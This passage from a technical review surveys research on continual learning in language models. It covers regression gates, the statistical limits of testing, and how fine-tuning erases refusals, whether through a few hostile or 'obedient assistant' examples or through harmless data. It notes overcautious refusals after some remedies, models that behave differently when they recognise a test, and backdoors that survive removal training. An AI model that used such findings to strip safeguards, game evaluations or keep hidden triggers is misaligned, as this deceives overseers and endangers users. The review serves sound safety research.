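| 6 | 37.6% | 100% |

Some shares exceed 100% because replay kept teaching the older facts. In a second run, scores on the earlier batches were between 92.8% and 122.7% of their first values. But the model's ability to learn fell by about half in both runs, from 76.1% to 37.6% in the first and from 81.8% to 44.7% in the second.

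The model also lost abilities it had before the first update. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage, its score fell 13.7 points, from 67.7% to 54.0%. More than half of that loss came with the first batch. Scores on three other tests, two of school science and one of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A developer who measured retention only on the new facts would have missed these losses.

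Replay accounted for most of the retention. In a matching experiment, a model with 1.7 billion weights kept 84.9% of its score on the first batch when the researchers replayed earlier batches and 16.7% when they did not. The released file was recoverable between updates in both cases.

Each update also uses up part of the room in the cells. In one run on the smaller model, every new batch left about 82.5% of the room that was there before, and learning fell at nearly the same rate. If $a$ is the amount learned from the first batch and this pattern continued forever, the total would be

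$$a\,(1 + 0.825 + 0.825^2 + \dots) = \frac{a}{1 - 0.825} \approx 5.7\,a$$

Liu and colleagues found this pattern with one starting file but not another. A further experiment suggested that lack of room explains only about a quarter of the decline. They warn that a model can become unable to learn while still passing every check on its codes.

To make more room, they round the updated weights into a new 4-bit file, a step they call consolidation. They did this twice in each Qwen3-8B run, after the second and fourth batches. In the first run, the two consolidations changed 33.4% and then 34.6% of the codes. After a consolidation, rounding the weights recovers the newest file, so an operator who wants the original release needs a saved copy, as with any other method.

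The six batches came from one generator and shared sentence templates, so the test did not cover learning very different material. It also covered only learning facts, and the researchers leave changes in behaviour to future work.

### Rejecting updates that make a category worse

If test results do not carry over to an updated model, someone has to retest it before release. Shu, Dan and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *ESCROW* for a system at the bank BMO that checks financial documents in mortgage applications. The system's model stays fixed and follows written instructions. A language model proposes new wording for these instructions based on reviewers' corrections and policy changes. A compliance officer can review every accepted change in a readable comparison of the old and new text.

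A proposed version passes only if, for every category $c$ of case,

$$P_c(\text{new}) \ge (1-\epsilon)\,P_c(\text{start})$$

$P_c$ is the pass rate in that category, and $\epsilon$ is the largest loss the bank allows, normally 5% of the starting rate. A category that starts at 80% must therefore stay at 76% or above. Like Li and colleagues' model developmental safety, the rule protects each category separately, but it allows small losses.

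Testing always compares the new version with the one at the start of the maintenance run. If each version only had to reach 95% of the previous version's performance, ten updates could lower the minimum to about 60% of its starting level.

In one experiment, the rule rejected four of nine proposed versions. Each looked better on total accuracy and cost than a version the system was keeping, but lost too much in at least one category. Shu and colleagues used only about 40 new cases, spread over three categories, to develop these versions, so chance may explain some of the rejections. Accuracy on separate test cases was 76.2% with the normal tolerance, 74.8% with no tolerance and 74.3% with no limit on losses. Those differences are within the margin of error.

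The starting version changes with each maintenance run, so small losses could still add up over several runs. To guard against this, the system keeps cases it has solved and retests a sample of them. The researchers replayed four rounds of feedback from the bank, with 210 cases in each. The pass rate on old cases fell from 85.7% to 70% without the stored cases, but stayed near 84% with them.

That result partly reflects how the system uses the old cases. It shows some of them to the language model that rewrites the instructions, then draws its tests from the same collection. On 210 cases not used in the updates, storing old cases raised the final pass rate by only 3.3 points (95% interval, −4 to +10).

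### What a clean pass leaves open

Even a perfect result on old cases leaves room for failures elsewhere. Suppose an updated model fails on a fraction $p$ of requests, and a tester picks $n$ requests at random. The chance that the model passes all of them is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean pass, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

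If a model passes all 100 cases in a test, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, it would fail on about 30,000 of a million similar requests. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

Experiments on agents show the same limit in practice. When Kang and colleagues allowed no losses on their stored cases, the agent still lost 0.39 points to forgetting on other questions. Cheng and colleagues later ran 27 more sequences in which the agent used each lesson only on its own kind of program. None of the 63 accepted updates lowered the next overall score. But updates within a sequence depend on each other, so the researchers counted sequences instead, and the 95% interval for the share of sequences with a harmful update extends to 12.5%.

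The rule of three also assumes the tester checks only one model. A version that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 random cases. If an automated system tries 20 such versions, each with its own weak spots, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. A developer who searches for a version that passes therefore needs a fresh set of cases for the final check.

Random cases are also a poor guide to attacks, since an attacker looks for the requests on which the model fails.

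### Testing possible trajectories

A developer who retests a system learns only about the version tested. If a system learns separately from each user, there may soon be millions of versions, and Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test each one after every change. They propose studying the trajectories that a system's behaviour could take as it learns.

Before release, evaluators would put copies of the system through long simulated histories. Some histories would follow a script, including scripted attacks. Others would involve simulated users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose its own next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning and measure the system's abilities and behaviour. The results would show which kinds of experience tend to make the system unsafe, and how often ordinary use does so.

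The recorded histories would then serve as training data for a monitor. The monitor would use a system's present state and upcoming inputs to forecast how its behaviour will change, and would estimate how certain that forecast is. An operator could intervene before a refusal weakened. For a system like CodeBot, the monitor might predict that another month of users' objections would make CodeBot give in too easily.

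This is mostly a plan, and the researchers describe two ways it could fail. A system might be chaotic, with tiny differences growing until prediction becomes impossible. If a difference of one part in a million doubled with every session, it would be as large as the whole after about 20 sessions. Or a system might have several stable patterns of behaviour and settle into one of them depending on its early experience. One simulated history that led to an unsafe pattern would prove that the danger exists, but evaluators might never find one, and no number of safe histories could rule it out.

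Pacchiardi and colleagues want developers to choose learning methods that reduce these problems, such as update rules that make small differences shrink over time. Developers could also limit how much a system learns before someone checks it, or install a "circuit-breaker" that pauses or reverses learning when the monitor's forecasts become unreliable. These measures are voluntary, and the researchers expect that some developers will not adopt them without regulation.

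### Costs and compromised tests

Repeated testing takes more work as a system learns more. If an agent keeps 80 test cases per task, as in the experiment by Kang and colleagues, then after 100 tasks it will have 8,000 old cases to run for every proposed update. Shu and colleagues call evaluation their main bottleneck. Testing a sample takes less work, but by the rule of three, the smaller the sample, the higher the failure rate that could go undetected. Simulated histories would take even more work, because the system has to run through each one before anyone can test the result.

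Testing can also change a system that is still learning, because the system may adapt to the tests, as Chan warned. Evaluators can prevent this by switching learning off or by testing a copy and then discarding it. Neither method helps if the system has learned about the tests elsewhere, for example from a published description, and behaves differently when it recognises one. Evaluators can keep their questions private and write new ones, but this adds to the cost.

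Undoing an update by restoring last month's version also removes everything useful the system has learned since, unless the operator can separate the good changes from the bad. Separating them is fairly easy when the changes are stored as dated notes, but much harder when several updates have changed the same weights. Restoring an earlier version also cannot reverse what the system has already done, such as approving a mortgage or giving someone instructions for an attack. Reversible updates therefore work best where tests find faults quickly and mistakes made before then do little harm.

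## Do updates erase safety behaviour, and can it be frozen in place?

The case for locking safety behaviour depends on the assumptions that further training erases this behaviour and that developers can find and freeze the part of the model that produces it. Researchers have tested both, mostly on refusals, because the harmful requests a model answers are fairly easy to count.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

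In 2023, Qi and co-authors found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Li and Kim (2024) report in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* that Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model with extensive safety training, gave highly harmful answers to 0.3% of the dangerous requests in a test set before fine-tuning. The rate was 16% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 19% after fine-tuning on Dolly, both collections of everyday instructions and answers. In a deliberate attack, ten hostile examples are enough to break a model's refusals, according to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026).

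Researchers agree that updates can erase safety behaviour, but they disagree about why. The model may be forgetting how to refuse harmful requests, or the new data may be teaching it to comply with them. These two causes call for different remedies.

### Methods against forgetting

If refusals disappear because the model forgets them, methods designed to prevent forgetting should preserve them. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested six such methods in *Unforgotten Safety*. They imagined a company that trains a model to be safe and then fine-tunes it on data that a customer uploads. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, film reviews or Python code. The table gives the attack success rate, which here means the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered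 unsafely, averaged over three test sets.

| Method | Needs stored safety examples | After mathematics | After film reviews | After code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | No | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| MagMax | No | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% |
| Learning without Forgetting | No | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
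| Dark Experience Replay | Yes | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Refresh Learning | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

MagMax merges the models from the two stages of training, keeping the larger change to each weight. Refresh Learning replays old examples and adds a brief unlearning step before each update.

Every method helped, but some did so at a high price. Elastic weight consolidation cut the model's score on code from 20.7% to 8.5%, and Refresh Learning cut its accuracy on film reviews from 95.4% to 87.3%. Alssum and colleagues prefer Dark Experience Replay, which lost less than 3 points on any task. It minimises

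$$L_{\text{user}}(w) + \lambda \times \text{average of } \lVert f_w(x) - z\rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{user}}(w)$ is the loss on the customer's data. Each $x$ is a stored harmful request, $f_w(x)$ is the current model's list of scores for possible next tokens, and $z$ is the list the model gave just after its safety training. This is close to Chaudhry's lock loss, with harmful requests as the anchor points and the model's own output in place of the router's.

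When a tenth of the customer's data was harmful, ordinary fine-tuning left attack success rates of 77% to 87%, while Dark Experience Replay kept them between 1.7% and 5.9%. On mathematics, the method used 250 stored examples, and 50 worked almost as well. It also cut the attack success rate from about 80% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and 4.0% on Gemma-2B. But the model became overcautious, refusing 9% to 16% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

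Replay's success is weak evidence about why refusals were lost, since training on refusals would teach a model to refuse regardless of the cause. Learning without Forgetting is a better test because it uses no safety examples during fine-tuning. It only keeps the model's internal signals close to their old values while the model trains on the customer's data. It also preserved refusals, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had been disturbing them by accident.

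Alssum and colleagues accept that forgetting is only part of the problem when the data is harmful, because the model is also trained on examples that contradict its safety training. When a fifth of the mathematics data was harmful, the attack success rate under Learning without Forgetting rose to 56%. The method appears unaffected when a tenth of the data is harmful, but the paper reports exactly the same rates as for clean data on each of the three tasks, which may be a copying error.

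### Lost access and lost knowledge

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) use "spurious forgetting" to mean a drop in performance that occurs when a model retains knowledge but stops applying it. They designed an experiment to distinguish this from a real loss of knowledge.

Researchers invented 200,000 people and gave each one six facts, such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them, then trained it to answer questions about that group. When they next trained it on 20,000 people outside the group, its accuracy on the earlier questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

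To test whether the model had lost the old facts, the researchers saved copies of it at different points in this training. They briefly retrained each copy on half the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not include the test answers, so a copy could do well only if those facts were still in its weights. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% in copies from the end. The model had lost about 4% of what it knew, although its ordinary test score suggested a loss of 80% or more.

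Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in safety training. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that presented the model as an absolutely obedient assistant, and its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99%. This result is harder to interpret than the one on invented people, because ten examples might also be enough to teach refusals to a model that had never learned them.

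*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes another kind of repair. The researchers extracted a simple component of the safety training in the same Llama model, fine-tuned the model until its safety broke down, and then put the component back. This reduced the rate of harmful answers to 8%. Both repairs suggest that fine-tuning damages only a small part of what the model needs in order to refuse. Refusal training also leaves the knowledge needed to answer harmful requests in the model.

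If a test shows that an update has removed a model's refusals, a developer can restore them with little data. Ten examples can raise a safety score from 0% to 99%, but an equally small set can also undo the repair.

### Why refusals are easy to overwrite

Chat models answer ordinary requests in many different ways but tend to refuse in the same few words. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening among its answers to harmless requests appeared in about 1% of them. They argue that stock refusals are outliers, meaning text that is far from the model's usual language and barely depends on what the user asked. A model learns such text quickly, and later training overwrites it quickly.

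Researchers trained models to answer harmful requests with a stock refusal, a fixed sentence on an unrelated subject, or a response written for each request. The models learned the stock refusal and the unrelated sentence in much the same way, almost perfectly within about 100 steps.

The researchers also compared the lengths of gradients at the model's output layer. An example's gradient shows how training would change each weight to reduce the loss on that example, and its length measures how strongly the example would change the weights overall. The length was 58.6 for the stock refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string, 26.2 for a fixed explanation of the refusal, and 7.3 for responses written for each request.

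They then compared three kinds of safety training on models that had none. They trained each model on 9,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, then on 10,000 more harmless instructions. For the harmful requests, they used stock refusals, an existing chat model's answers, or "natural" responses, which they obtained by asking a chat model to analyse why each request was harmful. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

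| Model | Safety responses | Harmful answers after safety training | Harmful answers after further training | Share of safe answers retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49% | 75% | 50% |
| | Chat model's answers | 47% | 64% | 68% |
| | Natural responses | 29% | 59% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 24% | 87% | 18% |
| | Chat model's answers | 18% | 73% | 33% |
| | Natural responses | 11% | 70% | 33% |
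| Llama-3-8B | Stock refusals | 42% | 80% | 35% |
| | Chat model's answers | 38% | 69% | 50% |
| | Natural responses | 35% | 61% | 61% |

Stock refusals retained the least safety behaviour on every model, which supports the outlier account. The case for natural responses is less clear. Training on them always led to the fewest harmful answers at the end, but on Qwen this was because they started well ahead, and the chat model's answers retained more. Even with natural responses, all three models gave harmful answers to most harmful requests after the further training.

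Zhang and colleagues also measured the original model's perplexity on the safety responses. Within each model, higher perplexity correlated with greater loss of safety (0.49 to 0.67), but across all models the correlation was only 0.28. They describe perplexity as a predictor of forgetting, not its cause.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined which new training examples weaken safety most. They measured the gradient of every example in the Dolly dataset and fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B on different fifths of it. Training on the examples with the largest gradients raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 18.4%. Random examples raised it to 12.7%, and examples with gradients closest to the median size raised it to 5.8%.

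The examples with long gradients mostly called for very short answers, such as a category name, where the chat model would have written more. So a harmless example can do damage through its format alone. Training on these examples also moved the model's predictions closer to those it made before any safety training. Bach and colleagues think models generally tend to revert in this way because their original training used far more text than their safety training.

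Their remedy is to select examples during training. The program discards examples with an unusually high or low loss from each batch, measures the gradients of the rest, and trains on the examples whose gradients are closest to the median. They tested it on four tasks in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four stages.

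| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Random examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Examples near the median gradient | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Selection did not noticeably reduce average task scores, and it needs no safety data, but it adds 51% to the computation. Part of the benefit may come from training on fewer examples, since random selection also helped. Capping the size of each update helped little, lowering the rate on Qwen2.5-7B only to 31.2%, so the choice of examples seems to matter.

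Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of safety behaviour to the wording of refusals, and Bach and colleagues attribute it to the new examples, but the explanations are compatible. In both, training on text unlike what the model would normally write changes its weights a lot. Safety training uses such text to teach the model to refuse, and later training on equally unfamiliar text can undo that training. This would also explain why the losses Zheng and colleagues observed were so fast and easy to reverse.

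*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More than Just a Few Tokens Deep* reports that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Later training on one-word answers would alter just those tokens. Extending safety training to later tokens is not an easy solution, though. Zhang and colleagues taught models to recover and refuse after a harmful opening. On Llama-3-8B with stock refusals, this raised the rate of harmful answers straight after safety training from 42% to 77%.

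The outlier account does not explain backdoors as well, because they can be unusual without being fragile. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. It can be as narrow and artificial as a stock refusal, yet *Beyond Safe Data* cites experiments in which implanted backdoors survived fine-tuning and even training meant to remove bad behaviour.

### Finding and freezing safety neurons

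If fine-tuning damages only a small part of the model, a developer might be able to freeze that part. Li and Kim, of North Carolina State University, developed a way to do this and presented it at a conference in April 2026. They reason that a model able to answer a harmful request already has the necessary knowledge, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between answering and refusing. They expect a choice this simple to need few neurons.

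To find those neurons, they run the model on a set of harmful requests and on a set of ordinary tasks. For each set, neuron $j$ gets an importance score

$$I_j = \text{variance of } x_j \times \lVert W_j \rVert^2$$

where $x_j$ is the neuron's signal and $W_j$ is the list of weights that carry it forward. A neuron scores highly if its signal varies a lot between inputs and has a strong influence on what follows. Li and Kim classify neurons that matter much more for harmful requests than for ordinary tasks as safety-critical. Those that matter much more for ordinary tasks are utility-critical, and those with low scores on both are redundant. The rest, which they call complex, serve both purposes.

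They checked the classification by deleting neurons. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, deleting the 1.3% of neurons classified as safety-critical raised the attack success rate from 18% to 84% when the model had no system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). Average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell by only 1.3 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a similar result.

The researchers then fine-tuned both models with some neurons frozen. The table gives the percentage of dangerous requests that received highly harmful answers.

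| Model and training data | Before | Nothing frozen | Safety-critical and top complex neurons frozen | Safety-critical and all complex neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

The results are more modest than Li's claim, in NC State's *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, that freezing these neurons "allows the model to retain the safety characteristics of the original model". Freezing the smaller set, about 7.5% of the neurons, prevented roughly half of the damage in Llama-2 and about a quarter or less in Llama-3. On another set of harmful requests, Llama-3's attack success rate after training on Dolly was 61% with nothing frozen and still 41% with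 the larger set frozen.

The larger set also covers most of the model. In Llama-2, the safety-critical, utility-critical and redundant neurons together make up about 29% of all neurons, so the complex ones make up about 71%. Freezing the complex and safety-critical neurons therefore freezes nearly three-quarters of the network. In Llama-3 the figure is about 87%, and the researchers also froze the first 12 layers to save computation.

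Freezing did not reduce the models' overall performance on ten standard tests. The main drawback was longer training, because Li and Kim doubled the number of passes through the data to reach the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning.

The comparison with LoRA shows that the choice of what to freeze matters. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2 with a LoRA adapter gave highly harmful answers to 25.2% of dangerous requests, even though its original weights were frozen. The rate was 16.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

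*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) provides separate evidence that a small share of neurons produces much of a model's safety behaviour. The researchers copied the signals of about 20,000 neurons from a safety-trained model into the version from before that training as it ran. These neurons were 3% to 6% of the total, and copying their signals reproduced over 90% of the safety improvement. Copying signals from random sets of the same size worked significantly less well.

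### Ways around frozen neurons

The deletion experiments show that refusals depend on certain neurons, but this does not imply that keeping those neurons fixed will preserve refusals. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested both claims on Llama-2 chat models in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. Their results supported the first claim and contradicted the second.

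Researchers scored each of a model's weights by multiplying it by its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They selected the weights that scored highest on refusals, excluding any that also scored highly on ordinary tasks. Deleting these weights, fewer than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while the model kept most of its general ability.

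Next, they froze the weights that mattered most for safety and fine-tuned the rest on a few harmless examples from Alpaca. The table gives the attack success rate afterwards.

| Weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

When fine-tuning used 100 examples, freezing two-thirds of the weights made almost no difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

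Li and Kim present their results as a correction to this finding, but fine-tuning did far more damage in one experiment than in the other. Both experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and tested it on requests from the same collection. With nothing frozen, the attack success rate reached 94% in one and only 5% in the other. Li and Kim also froze whole neurons instead of individual weights, which may work better. The simplest reading of both results is that freezing reduces mild damage but fails against heavier training. Wei and colleagues also found that freezing gave some resistance when the model changed only a little.

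Dronen and Balestriero's two conditions help explain why. Freezing neurons gives persistence but not resistance, because in both experiments the neurons still being trained could change the signals reaching the frozen ones. A frozen neuron that used to respond to a dangerous request may then receive a different signal and not respond. Training can also change later neurons so that they disregard or outweigh its output.

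Studies also point to different layers as the location of safety behaviour. Zheng and colleagues found that the layers nearest the input mattered most for spurious forgetting. Freezing them raised accuracy on earlier tasks from 11% to 44%, twice the best result from other methods that stored no old data. Bach and colleagues found signs of reversion in the final layer and none in the middle ones. Li and Kim found that models with safety training had a stronger preference for refusing at every depth than models without it. These findings do not contradict one another, because the studies measured different things, but together they do not identify a single place for a developer to put a lock.

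The neurons found so far also control only refusals. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that some refusal behaviour appears to be modular, but that this does not make safety as a whole a separate filter added to the model. For example, refusing a request for malware may depend on a few neurons, while avoiding sycophancy may depend on many more. Freezing also leaves refusals open to jailbreaks because, according to Li and Kim, current models decide whether to refuse only at the start of an answer.

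## What a write-once lock guarantees, and where the guarantee stops

In the refusal experiments, freezing part of a model failed because the rest of the model could still change the answer. A lock works better if it covers everything the answer depends on. If every weight and routing decision behind an output stays the same, the same input gives the same output, apart from numerical noise.

### Conditions for exact preservation

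A neural network computes its output one layer at a time. If $h_k$ stands for the signals leaving layer $k$, then

$$h_k = f_k(h_{k-1},\, W_k,\, R_k)$$

$W_k$ stands for the weights of layer $k$, and $R_k$ for its routing decision, meaning which adapters or modules act on the signals and how large a share each one gets. $h_0$ is the input. If $h_0$, $W_1$ and $R_1$ are the same as before an update, the first layer's output, $h_1$, is the same too. The second layer then receives the same signals as before, so if $W_2$ and $R_2$ are also unchanged, $h_2$ is unchanged. The same reasoning applies to each layer up to the last, which scores each possible next token. Chatbots usually pick among the likely tokens at random, so the wording of an answer can still vary, but each wording is as probable as it was before the update.

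Few designs meet these conditions in full.

| Design | Do the old weights stay fixed? | Do old inputs keep the same route? |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive networks, PackNet, separate adapters | Yes | Yes, if someone names the task correctly |
| EideticNet | Yes | Not always, because the classifier that predicts the task has to learn each new one |
| Latent-LoRA | Yes | Not exactly, because each new task competes for a share |
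| O-LoRA | Yes | No, because every new adapter acts on every input |
| Frozen safety neurons | Only some of them | There is no router, but other neurons can change the signals |

Certified regions give a weaker guarantee, that performance will stay above a limit while individual outputs change. An intact file also does not guarantee unchanged behavior, because under In-Cell Learning an operator can recover the released file exactly even though the running model behaves differently.

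### Numerical noise

An unchanged model can answer the same request differently at different times. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order of additions inside a language model often depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which varies with how busy the server is.

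These differences are tiny, and they usually matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same texts one at a time and then in batches of 32. The top choice of next token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, and the two leading scores were always within 0.05 of each other at those steps. But one changed token can change the rest of the answer. In a school mathematics test, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere between the two settings. With 32-bit numbers, no token changed in the first test, but using them takes about twice the memory and computation.

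Routers make all-or-nothing choices, so they can turn a small difference into a large one. If the last module to be selected and the first to be left out are almost tied, rounding can swap them. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) found that about 10% of routers chose differently in the program that trains such a model than in the program that runs it for users. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that these disagreements were a major source of the largest differences in output. One remedy is to record one program's choices and have the other reuse them. That works only for inputs the system has already processed, so a new input needs identical arithmetic as well as an identical router.

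The exception for numerical noise can matter in practice. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which changing only the software that ran a model shifted its benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. A developer who moves a locked model to new software should test it again.

### Where the lock on a weight field leaks

Chaudhry describes the lock in Non-Interfering Weight Fields as a hard constraint that makes forgetting "structurally impossible". The lock acts on the field, the small network that turns an input's coordinate into scores for the adapters. An old input keeps its exact output only if its coordinate, its adapter scores and the contents of the chosen adapters all stay the same. The lock loss covers the scores incompletely and does not cover the coordinate or the adapters' contents.

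The lock is a penalty added to the ordinary text loss. Because the penalty averages over 256 anchor points, changing one score by 0.5 at one anchor adds only $5 \times 0.25/256 \approx 0.005$ to the total loss. Training will favor that change if it lowers the text loss by more than that, and the change may be enough to swap one adapter for another. Chaudhry says that preservation is exact if the lock loss reaches zero, but training does not force it to zero.

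Without the separation loss, first-task perplexity rose 0.2% even though the lock loss was still active, which is a small failure of this kind. Chaudhry attributes the rise to the new task drifting into the locked region. The zero rise reported with both losses is only approximate, because the perplexities are given to two decimal places, and at 4.35 rounding could hide a rise of up to about 0.2%.

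Even if the lock loss reached zero, only the scores at the anchors would be guaranteed to stay the same, whereas Chaudhry says that scores would be the same everywhere in the committed region. Each anchor records 512 scores, one for each of 16 adapters in 32 layers, so 256 anchors impose 131,072 conditions. By the dimensions Chaudhry gives, the field has about 213,000 weights. That leaves roughly 80,000 independent ways to adjust the weights without changing any recorded score, and many of them would change scores between the anchors. The stable perplexity suggests that any such changes were small in this experiment.

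In another system, a check on stored points would have been very misleading. In *When Neural Collapse Fails to Route*, Larue (2026) studied an image classifier that learned 100 kinds of object in successive groups, while repeatedly retraining on 200 stored images. After training, it assigned almost all the stored images to the right group, but only 42.81% of new test images. It could still usually identify the object when Larue told it which group to consider. The whole network kept training here, so the gap would probably be smaller in a system with a frozen base, but a developer should still test a lock on inputs that training has not used.

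The committed region also leaves out 5% of the first task's training examples by design, or 200 of Chaudhry's 4,000. The anchors all lie inside the region. New requests of the same kind should fall outside it about as often as the training examples did, so around one in 20 would have no direct protection.

The network that assigns coordinates has no lock. The separation loss trains this network to give new inputs coordinates outside the old region, but this training can also move the coordinates of old inputs. An old input that moves away from its anchor gets the field's scores at its new location, however well the lock holds at the old one. Freezing this network alone would not prevent the movement, because its input comes from the model's first pass, which uses adapters that are still training.

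### A lock loss of zero with a changed output

The largest gap in the guarantee is that the lock loss does not penalise changes to the adapters. The field computes its scores from the coordinate alone, and the adapters' weights do not appear in the lock loss. This contradicts Chaudhry's argument that the adapters cannot change their contribution to a locked task without changing the field's output, which the lock loss would penalise.

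For example, suppose a single adapter receives an input of 1, its two matrices are the single numbers 2 and 3, and its fixed scale is 1. Training on a new task then raises the 3 to 3.5.

| | Before the new task | After the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Share given to the adapter | 1 | 1 |
| Adapter's contribution to the output | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3.5 = 7 |
| Lock loss | 0 | 0 |

The router has kept its choice perfectly, and the output has still changed.

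Chaudhry measured no forgetting even though the adapters were free to change, probably because the two tasks mostly used different adapters, as Chaudhry's charts suggest. If no new example selects an adapter, training on the new task leaves it unchanged, except that Chaudhry's training settings would shrink it very slightly at each step, the side effect McKee and colleagues warned about. If so, keeping the tasks apart protected the contents of the old adapters, and the lock loss helped only by holding the old routes in place.

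### The third task

That separation can last for at most two tasks. Each bank holds 16 adapters and each input uses eight, so two tasks can divide a bank between them without overlap. If they do, every adapter a third task selects will already belong to one of them.

The developer could let the third task train those adapters, which would change the earlier tasks' outputs, or freeze them and let the third task only choose and mix them. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight adapters from 16, so mixing might be enough for a skill that resembles the old ones. It would not be enough for a skill that needs something none of the adapters contains.

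Chaudhry proposes adding adapters when the banks fill up. Eight more at each of the 224 places would add about 161 million weights, roughly 24 times as many as one of the separate adapters in Chaudhry's comparison. The new adapters would also need scores, which the old records do not contain. At an old coordinate, a new adapter could score highly enough to displace one of the original eight even if all 16 recorded scores were unchanged.

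### What it would cost to close the gaps

More freezing could repair every one of these weaknesses, at a price.

| Gap | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The lock loss is a penalty and covers only 256 points | Keep a frozen copy of the field for each committed region | About 0.2 million weights per task, and any new input that lands in the region gets the old routing |
| The region leaves out 5% of examples | Widen it to include them all | Less room for other tasks, and unusual inputs can still fall outside |
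| Coordinates can move | Freeze the network that assigns them, and use only the base model in the first pass | Training can no longer push a new task away from an old one that resembles it |
| Adapters can change | Freeze every adapter that a committed task uses | At least half of each bank for the first task, and possibly all of it after two |
| New adapters can enter old routes | Bar them from committed regions | Old skills cannot benefit from later learning |

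Widening the region by even 10% in every direction multiplies its volume by about 450, because the coordinates have 64 dimensions.

With all five repairs, an old input inside a committed region would keep its exact output. But the system would then closely resemble a set of separate frozen adapters with a frozen router, and would lose much of the flexibility that was supposed to distinguish it from them.

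A developer might hope to freeze only some of these parts. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, analysed this case for a simple linear model that freezes its shared weights and trains a smaller set again for each task. One part of the expected forgetting is

$$\frac{n}{p}\,\lVert q_2 - q_1\rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of new examples, $p$ is the larger number of weights still training, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the ideal values of those weights for the old and new tasks. So forgetting generally remains unless the tasks want the same settings. Their theory favours partial freezing over training everything when the two tasks are close.

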